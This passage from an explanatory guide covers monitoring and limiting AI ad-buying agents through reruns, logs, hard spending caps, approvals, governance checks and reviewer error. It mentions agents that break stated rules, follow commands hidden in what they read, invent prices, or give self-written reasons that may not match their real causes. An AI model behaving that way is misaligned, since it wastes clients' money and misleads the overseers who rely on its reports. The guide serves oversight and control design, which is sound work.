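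Operators can't always turn this variation off. Newer Claude models don't allow any change to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, according to Anthropic's guide. Even when operators can turn it off, repeated runs are more informative. If the agent cuts the bid in only six of 20 runs on the original data, the real cut was partly due to chance, and no explanation based on CPA can fully account for it.

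The operator should also change something that ought not to matter, such as the campaign's name. Li, Ma and colleagues used a similar control when they removed an internal signal linked to finding security flaws. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, but removing random signals also changed it in 5 to 11. If renaming the campaign affects the agent almost as much as halving the CPA, the operator has little reason to trust the CPA explanation.

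CPA may have mattered even if holding it at $20 doesn't change the agent's decision. Suppose the brief contains an old instruction to favour another lamp, and either that instruction or the higher CPA would be enough to cause a cut. The agent would then still make the cut with CPA held at $20. The operator can detect this by also testing versions without the instruction. If the decision does change, that shows only that CPA affects what the agent tends to do with that data. It can't prove what happened inside the model on the original run, or that the cut was a good decision.

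The test also has practical obstacles. With some newer Claude models, changing an earlier message causes an error if the conversation still includes reasoning that Claude wrote after it. Anthropic lets developers drop that reasoning, but the model then continues without it. Rerunning the decision from the start is cleaner, but the agent may then request a report that nobody saved. The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model. The effort is easier to justify for a large budget shift or a repeated pattern of cuts than for a single 25-cent change.

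### What doesn't depend on the explanation

Most of an agent's explanation consists of ordinary factual claims that an operator can check without deciding whether to trust the agent.

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| "I read the seven-day report" | The saved tool call, including its dates and attribution window |
| "CPA had risen to $40" | The data the connector returned at the time |
| "I lowered the bid to 75 cents" | The platform's change history |
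| "I had permission to change bids" | The settings of the login and connector, and the operator's instructions |
| "CPA fell after the change" | Later spending and sales, once delayed conversions have arrived |
| "I cut the bid because CPA rose" | Repeated reruns, which give only a probable answer |

The first five checks would catch many of the expensive mistakes, such as using a report for the wrong dates, whether or not the agent mentioned them. Permissions need two separate checks, because the agent's login may let it change bids that the operator didn't want changed. A fall in CPA after the cut doesn't prove that the cut caused it, since a competitor may have left the auction the same day.

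## Logs, approvals and spending limits

An operator can check an edit both before and after it takes effect. Suppose the lamp shop lets its agent change budgets in one ad account, caps each campaign at $80 a day and requires the owner's approval for any budget increase of more than $5. The agent then proposes raising one campaign's daily budget from $50 to $60.

### One budget increase from proposal to reversal

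| Step | What happens | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | The connector confirms that the agent may edit budgets in this account | An edit to another client's account | A bad edit to the right account |
| Hard limit | Software compares $60 with the $80 cap | An extra zero, which would make it $600 | An affordable increase for a bad campaign |
| Human approval | The owner reviews the proposal and the data behind it | Sign-ups from the wrong customers, if she knows to look | Anything the approval screen leaves out |
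| Execution | The connector sends the new budget and reads it back | A lost reply or a rejected edit | A sound edit based on wrong data |
| Log entry | Software saves the data, the proposal, the approval and the result | Nothing at the time, but it helps someone trace a mistake later | Checks the agent never made |
| Alert | Software emails the owner if the seven-day CPA passes $30 | A clear rise in cost | Poor results from the extra $10, hidden in the average |
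| Reversal | The owner restores the $50 budget | Further spending at the higher budget | Money the campaign has already spent |

The hard limit has to apply to the amount the platform will use. If an agent mistakenly multiplies a ¥3,000 budget by 100, a check made before the multiplication will approve it because the amount is still ¥3,000. Reading the budget back may not reveal the error, because a connector that wrongly multiplies by 100 when it sends may also divide by 100 when it reads.

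An approval can also go out of date. If the owner approves the increase at 9 a.m. and an employee raises the same budget to $75 at noon, setting it to $60 would now be a cut, and adding $10 would take it past the $80 cap. The software should repeat the earlier checks just before it acts. AdCrunch's connector handles part of this problem in its planning tool. According to *campaign_plan_approve*, the agent must submit the revision number of the plan it read, so that the approval applies to the content the user saw. Requests for approval can also expire. Surface, a software vendor, gives an example rule that sends any weekly reallocation above $2,000, or 10% of campaign spending, to a named manager, who has four hours to check the source data and the tracking. If the manager doesn't respond in time, the agent does nothing.

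The log needs an entry before each action as well as after it. Saha (2026), in *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)*, proposes that one program decide whether an action may proceed and save that decision before another program carries out the action and reports the result. If the second program crashes halfway, the log still contains an unfinished action to investigate, whereas a log written only afterwards might contain nothing. The proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted standard, but it clearly sets out what a complete set of checks would involve.

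### Why an instruction is not a limit

Instead of enforcing a limit in software, an operator could tell the agent never to set a budget above $80. The model would usually comply, but the rule is only text that it reads along with reports, emails and web pages. It might misinterpret the rule, lose it from a long conversation or follow a contrary command hidden in something it read. The models Lee and colleagues tested sometimes broke even rules stated directly in the user's instruction. At a conference for ad buyers that Digiday covered, one attendee complained that a language model "will reinterpret your intent over time".

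Software outside the model enforces a hard limit by comparing the agent's request with a fixed number. If the limit is 80 and the new budget is higher, the connector does not send it, whatever reasons the agent gives. Meta's account rules can likewise block budget changes that the assistant program attempts. Brinsa (2026), in *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, applies the same distinction between instruction and enforcement to approvals. After an executive at the agency WPP Media said that humans should be involved in every task, Brinsa asked whether the software enforced this.

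In some products, it is hard to tell a hard limit from an instruction. In August, PubMatic (2026) announced controls for its buying agents that an administrator sets up by describing the rules in ordinary language. If the system turns "no more than $80 a day" into a fixed number, the result is a hard limit. If a model interprets the sentence each time, the rule is closer to an instruction. PubMatic doesn't explain in the announcement which happens, but a customer could find out by requesting $81 in a test campaign, then $60 followed by another $30 the same day.

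A hard limit also covers only the routes where someone has installed it, so Saha's draft requires every route to a controlled action to be supervised.

### Comparing the limits

The following table shows how five controls would work if the lamp shop's agent misread its reports and kept raising a live campaign's $50 budget.

| Control | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The budget stays at $50 until a person changes it | The person may follow the agent's bad advice |
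| New campaigns start paused | The agent raises the budget freely, because this campaign is already running | No protection for live campaigns |
| 20% cap on each change | Ten changes take the budget to about $310 a day | Small increases add up |
| $1,800 monthly cap for the account | At $310 a day, the money runs out in about six days | One bad campaign can use up everyone's budget |
| Automatic stop when the seven-day CPA passes $40 | The campaign may spend a week's budget first | Late sales can make a healthy campaign stop |

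Of these controls, only the total cap firmly limits the month's loss while still letting the agent act. It works best with a cap on each change, which slows the agent enough for someone to notice a problem. A risk budget also limits how much the agent may commit before results arrive.

An automatic stop needs careful design because stopping isn't always safe. If it interrupts an agent that is moving $20 from one campaign to another, the account may keep the increase without the matching cut. Saha's draft includes a "kill switch" that blocks further actions, but the agent's earlier budget increases would remain in place, so the operator needs a separate way to pause the campaigns.

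Brinsa recommends giving an agent a defined job instead of a general degree of autonomy. A monitoring agent would get read-only access. An agent that sets up campaigns could prepare them for approval but not activate them. An agent allowed to spend would need a named budget and limits. *Agentic Ad Buying via MCP*, a blog post by the agency Davies Meyer, suggests starting with one agent in one account and allowing it only to pause ads and adjust budgets within a set range.

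Companies that sell ad-buying software limit their agents in different ways. PPC Land's *PubMatic guardrails block AI agents from unapproved ad inventory* (2026) reports that Yahoo required human approval for certain actions when it launched its agents in January, while Adform gave agents 29 skills that can only read data. Adform therefore doesn't have to control an agent's edits, but its customers lose any time the agent would have saved by making them.

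### What agencies and advertisers have put in place

The most detailed public example is a test by the agency Rise with a supermarket client. The test uses a PubMatic audit log that flags when an agent "drifts" outside its settings. A PubMatic director told Digiday that the log time-stamps each change and records its details, including whether the agent made it through the interface.

The log is part of a larger system. An agent may use only ad space, audiences and creative that the buyer has already approved. To exceed its authority, it must notify a person, who confirms the decision with a one-time passcode. The buyer names a backup approver in advance so that campaigns aren't blocked when the usual approver is on holiday. If a required setting such as the location is missing, the agent stops.

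A separate PubMatic feature addresses some of the gaps in the log kept by Liapakis's agent. PPC Land reports that the feature must record the alternatives an agent rejected, the assumptions it didn't verify and what it still didn't know. This record is useful to a reviewer, but a model writes it, so the stated reasons may not be what caused the agent's decision.

Rise hasn't published how much its agents spent, how many campaigns they ran or whether the log caught a mistake. By August, PubMatic's system had run more than 80 autonomous campaigns across all its customers, so there is little experience to draw on. The test shows that an agency thinks such a log is worth trying, but not yet that the log reduces losses.

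Bayer limits how much its agents can give to established data providers to keep money for testing new ones, rather than to prevent overspending. Bayer hasn't disclosed the amounts. It also requires data about people to be anonymous before a campaign uses it.

The agency Kelly Scott Madison uses an agent it calls "the librarian" to protect each client's brand voice. Other agents can query it for a client's acronyms and campaign names, which should reduce simple mistakes. But the librarian is only advisory if other agents can ignore its answers or publish without consulting it. The public description doesn't specify whether they can.

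The agency PMG uses saved instructions called skills to set out the steps an agent should follow. Skills probably make the agent's work more consistent, but they depend on the agent following them. PMG also gives each employee a daily allowance of tokens, which software can enforce.

### What the agents themselves cost

An agent costs money to run even when it changes nothing in an account. Campus Technology's *Gartner* (2026) explains that one agent task can involve several model calls, data retrieval and outside tools, whereas a simple chatbot produces one response. If each check of the lamp shop's account uses 200,000 tokens at $5 per million, one check a day costs $1, or 2% of a $50 daily advertising budget. Hourly checks cost $24 a day, almost half the budget.

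The most widely relevant figures come from the research firm Gartner, although accounts of its survey differ. Digiday describes an April survey of 1,300 senior marketers, in which 56% of companies were introducing AI tools without clear usage policies and marketing leaders were less likely than others to put financial controls on their teams' use of AI. Gartner (2026) describes a survey of 1,303 respondents from January to April, at organisations with annual revenue of at least $50 million. This is probably the same survey, but Gartner's release refers to leaders of various business functions, so "senior marketers" may be too narrow. The release doesn't include the 56% figure, but it reports that about 11% of organisations had no idea what their function spent on AI in 2025.

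Digiday also cites a Gartner estimate that 60% of organisations using AI will have cost overruns because they don't track usage. Campus Technology quotes a forecast that at least half of generative AI projects will exceed their budgets through 2028 because of poor technical design and a lack of know-how. Both are predictions, and neither is specific to advertising. A Gartner survey of 353 data and AI leaders, reported in BizTechReports' *Gartner Identifies Three Pillars for Deriving Value from AI* (2026), is closer to direct evidence. It found that 44% of organisations had adopted financial guardrails or similar cost management for AI.

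Agencies control these costs in different ways. Brainlabs gives employees tokens in tiers and reviews requests for more. At PMG, employees who keep reaching the daily cap may get a larger allowance or advice on using a cheaper model. Dept sends every request through a central gateway that chooses the model, partly because some clients require their data to stay in a particular country. Gartner's *The New AI Challenge Isn't Adoption. It's AI Spend* (2026) also recommends matching the model to the difficulty of the task.

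Token caps limit the agency's computing bill but don't protect the client's advertising budget, because an agent needs very few tokens to add a zero to a budget. A cap can also cause trouble if it stops an agent halfway through a set of edits, so it would be safer to block new tasks when the allowance runs low and let the current one finish.

### AdCP's governance check

AdCP specifies that a separate governance agent checks purchases between buying and selling agents. The buyer first registers a plan. In an example from AdCP's guide, the plan has a $500,000 budget, with 55% for online video, 30% for display ads and 15% for audio, and includes policies on children's privacy and alcohol advertising.

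The buying agent submits a proposed purchase to the governance agent, which approves it, denies it or sets conditions. The seller then has to run its own check before carrying out the purchase. This second check is the most valuable part of the design because it applies even if the buying agent skips the first. After the purchase, a report of the outcome reduces the plan's remaining budget.

AdCP's software reference describes a fairly thorough record, with fields for the decision, an explanation, the severity of any problem, the required conditions and an expiry time. The governance agent can also record its confidence and the reasons for any uncertainty. Some plans need a person's approval regardless of the amount of money involved. A software package that AdCP (2026) published in May lists housing, lending, employment and pharmaceutical advertising among the categories that require human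 review.

According to AdCP's documentation, the check has a weakness when several purchases happen at once, because the plan's budget goes down when someone reports a purchase, not when the governance agent approves it. Suppose $400,000 of the $500,000 budget is committed and two sellers each ask to carry out an $80,000 purchase within seconds of each other. Each purchase fits within the remaining $100,000, so both could pass, bringing the total to $560,000. A governance agent could prevent this by keeping its own count of approved but unreported purchases.

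Saha's draft requires that count. The first approval reserves $80,000, which leaves $20,000, so the second request fails. But an agent that keeps getting approvals without buying anything could tie up the whole budget, so the draft also requires the system to release the money if a deadline passes without a report.

AdCP also lets a buyer prove which plan a check used. Software puts the plan into a standard form and calculates a fingerprint from it:

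plan_hash = SHA-256(standard form of the plan), written as text.

Changing the budget by even one dollar produces a different fingerprint. Anyone who has the full plan can repeat the calculation and compare the fingerprints. Sellers normally can't do this because they don't receive the buyer's budget, although the guide claims that the fingerprint means other parties "don't have to trust the buyer's summary". The fingerprint is more useful to an auditor who later gets a copy of the plan. It can't show that the plan was sensible or that the governance agent applied it correctly.

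It is less clear how much of this works in practice. The guide calls campaign governance experimental and says it can change at six weeks' notice, and only sellers that declare support for it take part. AdCP's *Build a Governance Agent*, however, lists control of spending authority as stable. It also says there is no dedicated sample program for a governance agent, and that the automated test for the closest substitute checks its code types but not whether it governs anything. AdCP also provides scripted tests of an agent's behaviour. If a developer leaves out a required testing tool, the steps that matter are skipped and appear to pass, although the grader counts this as a failure. An operator choosing a governance product should ask for the detailed results.

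Agile Brand Guide, a marketing reference site, describes the protocol as if these protections were already in place. It says the governance agent escalates purchases that exceed an agent's authority, and approvals are sent as signed tokens that other agents can't forge. PubMatic claims to have working controls that check every AdCP purchase on its platform, whichever agent starts it. Those controls cover only PubMatic's platform, and PPC Land notes that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and The Trade Desk haven't joined AdCP.

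### Industry standards and tracing

IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for digital advertising, has a separate set called the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP). The name covers several projects that people had found hard to tell apart, including software kits for building buying and selling agents, according to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab names its agentic ad initiative AAMP*. In February, IAB Tech Lab listed one part, "Agentic Guardrails", as still in development. It would cover isolating agents from other systems, verifying them cryptographically and having them declare what they intend to do.

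AAMP 2.3, released on 30 July, added a field that identifies the source of a price, to stop agents from inventing prices. This would address the wrong prices that ad buyers complained about in May, but PPC Land's *AAMP 2.3 blocks AI agents from inventing ad prices* points out that the field helps only if both sides of a sale read and act on it. The release also expanded support for privacy checks, according to TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Upgrades Open Framework for Agentic Advertising*. By November, IAB Tech Lab had introduced AAMP 3.0 to standardise the process from a request for proposals to a purchase.

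Digiday's *IAB Tech Lab accelerates push to make agentic AI more practical* reports that the measurement company Kochava has integrated AAMP's kit for creating buying agents into its StationOne workspace. But a company can use the kit to build an agent without giving it a spending limit, so support for AAMP isn't evidence of any particular safeguard.

Developers often record what an agent did with OpenTelemetry, an open standard that isn't specific to advertising. It represents a task as a trace made up of timed steps called spans. In the lamp shop's case, one span might cover the whole morning check, with smaller spans inside it for fetching the report, calling the model and changing the budget. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give standard names to details such as the model, the tool and the number of tokens, so an agency with agents from three vendors could search their records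 together and calculate what each client's work cost.

Using OpenTelemetry doesn't guarantee a complete record, because a developer decides which steps to trace. It also doesn't block an agent's actions. Canvass' *Governance and delegated control*, the manual for a campaign tool, sensibly includes OpenTelemetry in a checklist alongside daily caps and approval notifications.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

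Most of these systems eventually depend on a person to approve or reject proposals. Psychologists have found that people often rely too much on a computer's advice (automation bias). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Those who had a highly reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than those without one. They missed events the aid didn't point out, and sometimes followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

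When approval requests are frequent, people stop reading them carefully. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many dismissals were justified because the alert didn't matter for that patient, but clinicians can easily miss an important one among so many.

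No published study appears to measure how well people review an advertising agent's proposals. Neither of these settings is much like an ad account, but an agency could easily recreate their conditions. If it runs 40 accounts and each agent makes five proposals a day, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each proposal needs almost seven hours a day. Most proposals will look reasonable, and the reviewer will learn that clicking "approve" is usually right. Tencent's results also suggest that users may be satisfied with some wrong answers.

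PubMatic's passcode proves that somebody with access to the code entered it, but not that they read the proposal. PPC Land values it as proof of who authorised a change, which could matter in a dispute with a client. If the agency's main worry is a careless reviewer, the passcode might add a step without making the review more careful.

A WPP Media executive has described a system in which one agent builds a campaign, a second checks it and a person gives final approval. The second agent could remove obvious errors before the person sees them. But if both agents use the same model and read the same faulty report, they may make the same mistake. The person may also review the campaign less carefully because an agent has already checked it.

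An agency can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding proposals with known errors to the queue and using software to block anyone from carrying them out. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, she probably misses between about a fifth and three fifths of similar errors. She may catch more if the screen shows the raw figures before the agent's explanation, so that she can form an opinion before reading a persuasive argument. This is a reasonable inference from research on automation bias, but an agency should test it on its own proposals.

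### When to let the agent act

Review is worth its cost if

p × c × L > r,

where p is the chance that a proposal is wrong, c is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L is the loss that catching it prevents and r is the cost of the review. Suppose the lamp shop's $10 increase would waste $70 over a week if it were wrong, the owner catches half of such errors, and her five minutes are worth $2.50. The review pays for itself only if more than about 7% of proposals are wrong (2.50 ÷ 35). For an agency considering an increase of $1,000 a day, the possible loss is $7,000, and the same review is worthwhile if one proposal in 1,400 is wrong.

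Waiting for approval can also cost money. If a website breaks at 2 a.m. and nobody can approve a pause until 9, an account that spends $50,000 a day at an even rate would spend more than $14,000 sending people to a broken page. An agent with permission to pause ads could save most of that. It could also pause a healthy campaign because of a faulty reading, so the operator would need an alert and an easy way to restart the campaign.

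This is a good reason to let agents make small, reversible changes on their own. Saha's draft follows similar reasoning, with four levels: reading data, acting automatically, acting automatically within a budget, and asking a person first. Irreversible actions can never run automatically, so an agent could pause an ad on its own but would need permission to email a customer list.

A budget increase is harder to classify. The owner can restore the $50 setting in seconds, but she can't recover the money spent in the meantime. The increase should therefore be measured by the most the campaign could spend before somebody checks it again. On Google, a $60 daily budget allows up to $120 of spending in one day, so a $10 increase is larger than it looks if the next check is a week away.

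Agile Brand Guide advises operators to start with strict limits and relax them as the record of good decisions grows. This is sensible, but the record needs to be long, because an agent that is wrong 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 100 decisions in a row right (0.97¹⁰⁰). A clean record of $10 changes is also little evidence of how the agent will handle $1,000 changes, and it may stop being relevant when the vendor replaces the model.

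### Who keeps the log

A log detailed enough to explain a decision may contain information that the operator shouldn't keep or share. If the lamp shop's agent reads a complaint email before changing an ad, a full record would include the customer's name and message, and might include the shop's profit margins. OpenTelemetry's conventions advise against recording prompts and responses by default because they can be sensitive, but without them an investigator would lack much of the information needed to reconstruct the decision.

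One compromise is to keep campaign figures in the main log and replace customers' details with reference numbers that only a few people can look up. AdCP similarly separates a buyer's full record from a version for outsiders. Before sharing a log, the buyer should limit it to the other party's purchases and remove the buyer's total budget and how that budget is split between channels.

Deleting logs quickly protects privacy, but operators have to keep them long enough to be useful. Yahoo's *Audit Logs* describes a history of campaign changes that covers the last 30 days, which may be too short if some of the conversions from a decision arrive later than that.

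The company that keeps the log may also have an interest in what the log shows. PubMatic supplies the agents, the limits and the audit record, and its main business is helping publishers sell ad space. PPC Land notes that the company's announcement mentions no outside verification, exportable format or independent standard for checking the record. It also found that PubMatic's claim about faster campaign setup went from "up to 87%" to "up to 98%" and back within a few months, without explanation. This is a reason not to rely on the log alone, though it doesn't suggest that the log is false.

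An operator can check a vendor's log against records that the vendor doesn't control. Every budget edit in Google's or Meta's change history should have a matching entry in the agent's log, and the amounts should agree with the invoice. If an entry is missing, an employee may have made the edit, a second agent may have access, or the log may be incomplete. This comparison won't find decisions that left no trace in either place. To find those, the operator could save a copy of the agent's tool calls before they reach the vendor. This is possible if the operator runs the connector, but may not be if the agent works entirely inside the vendor's platform.
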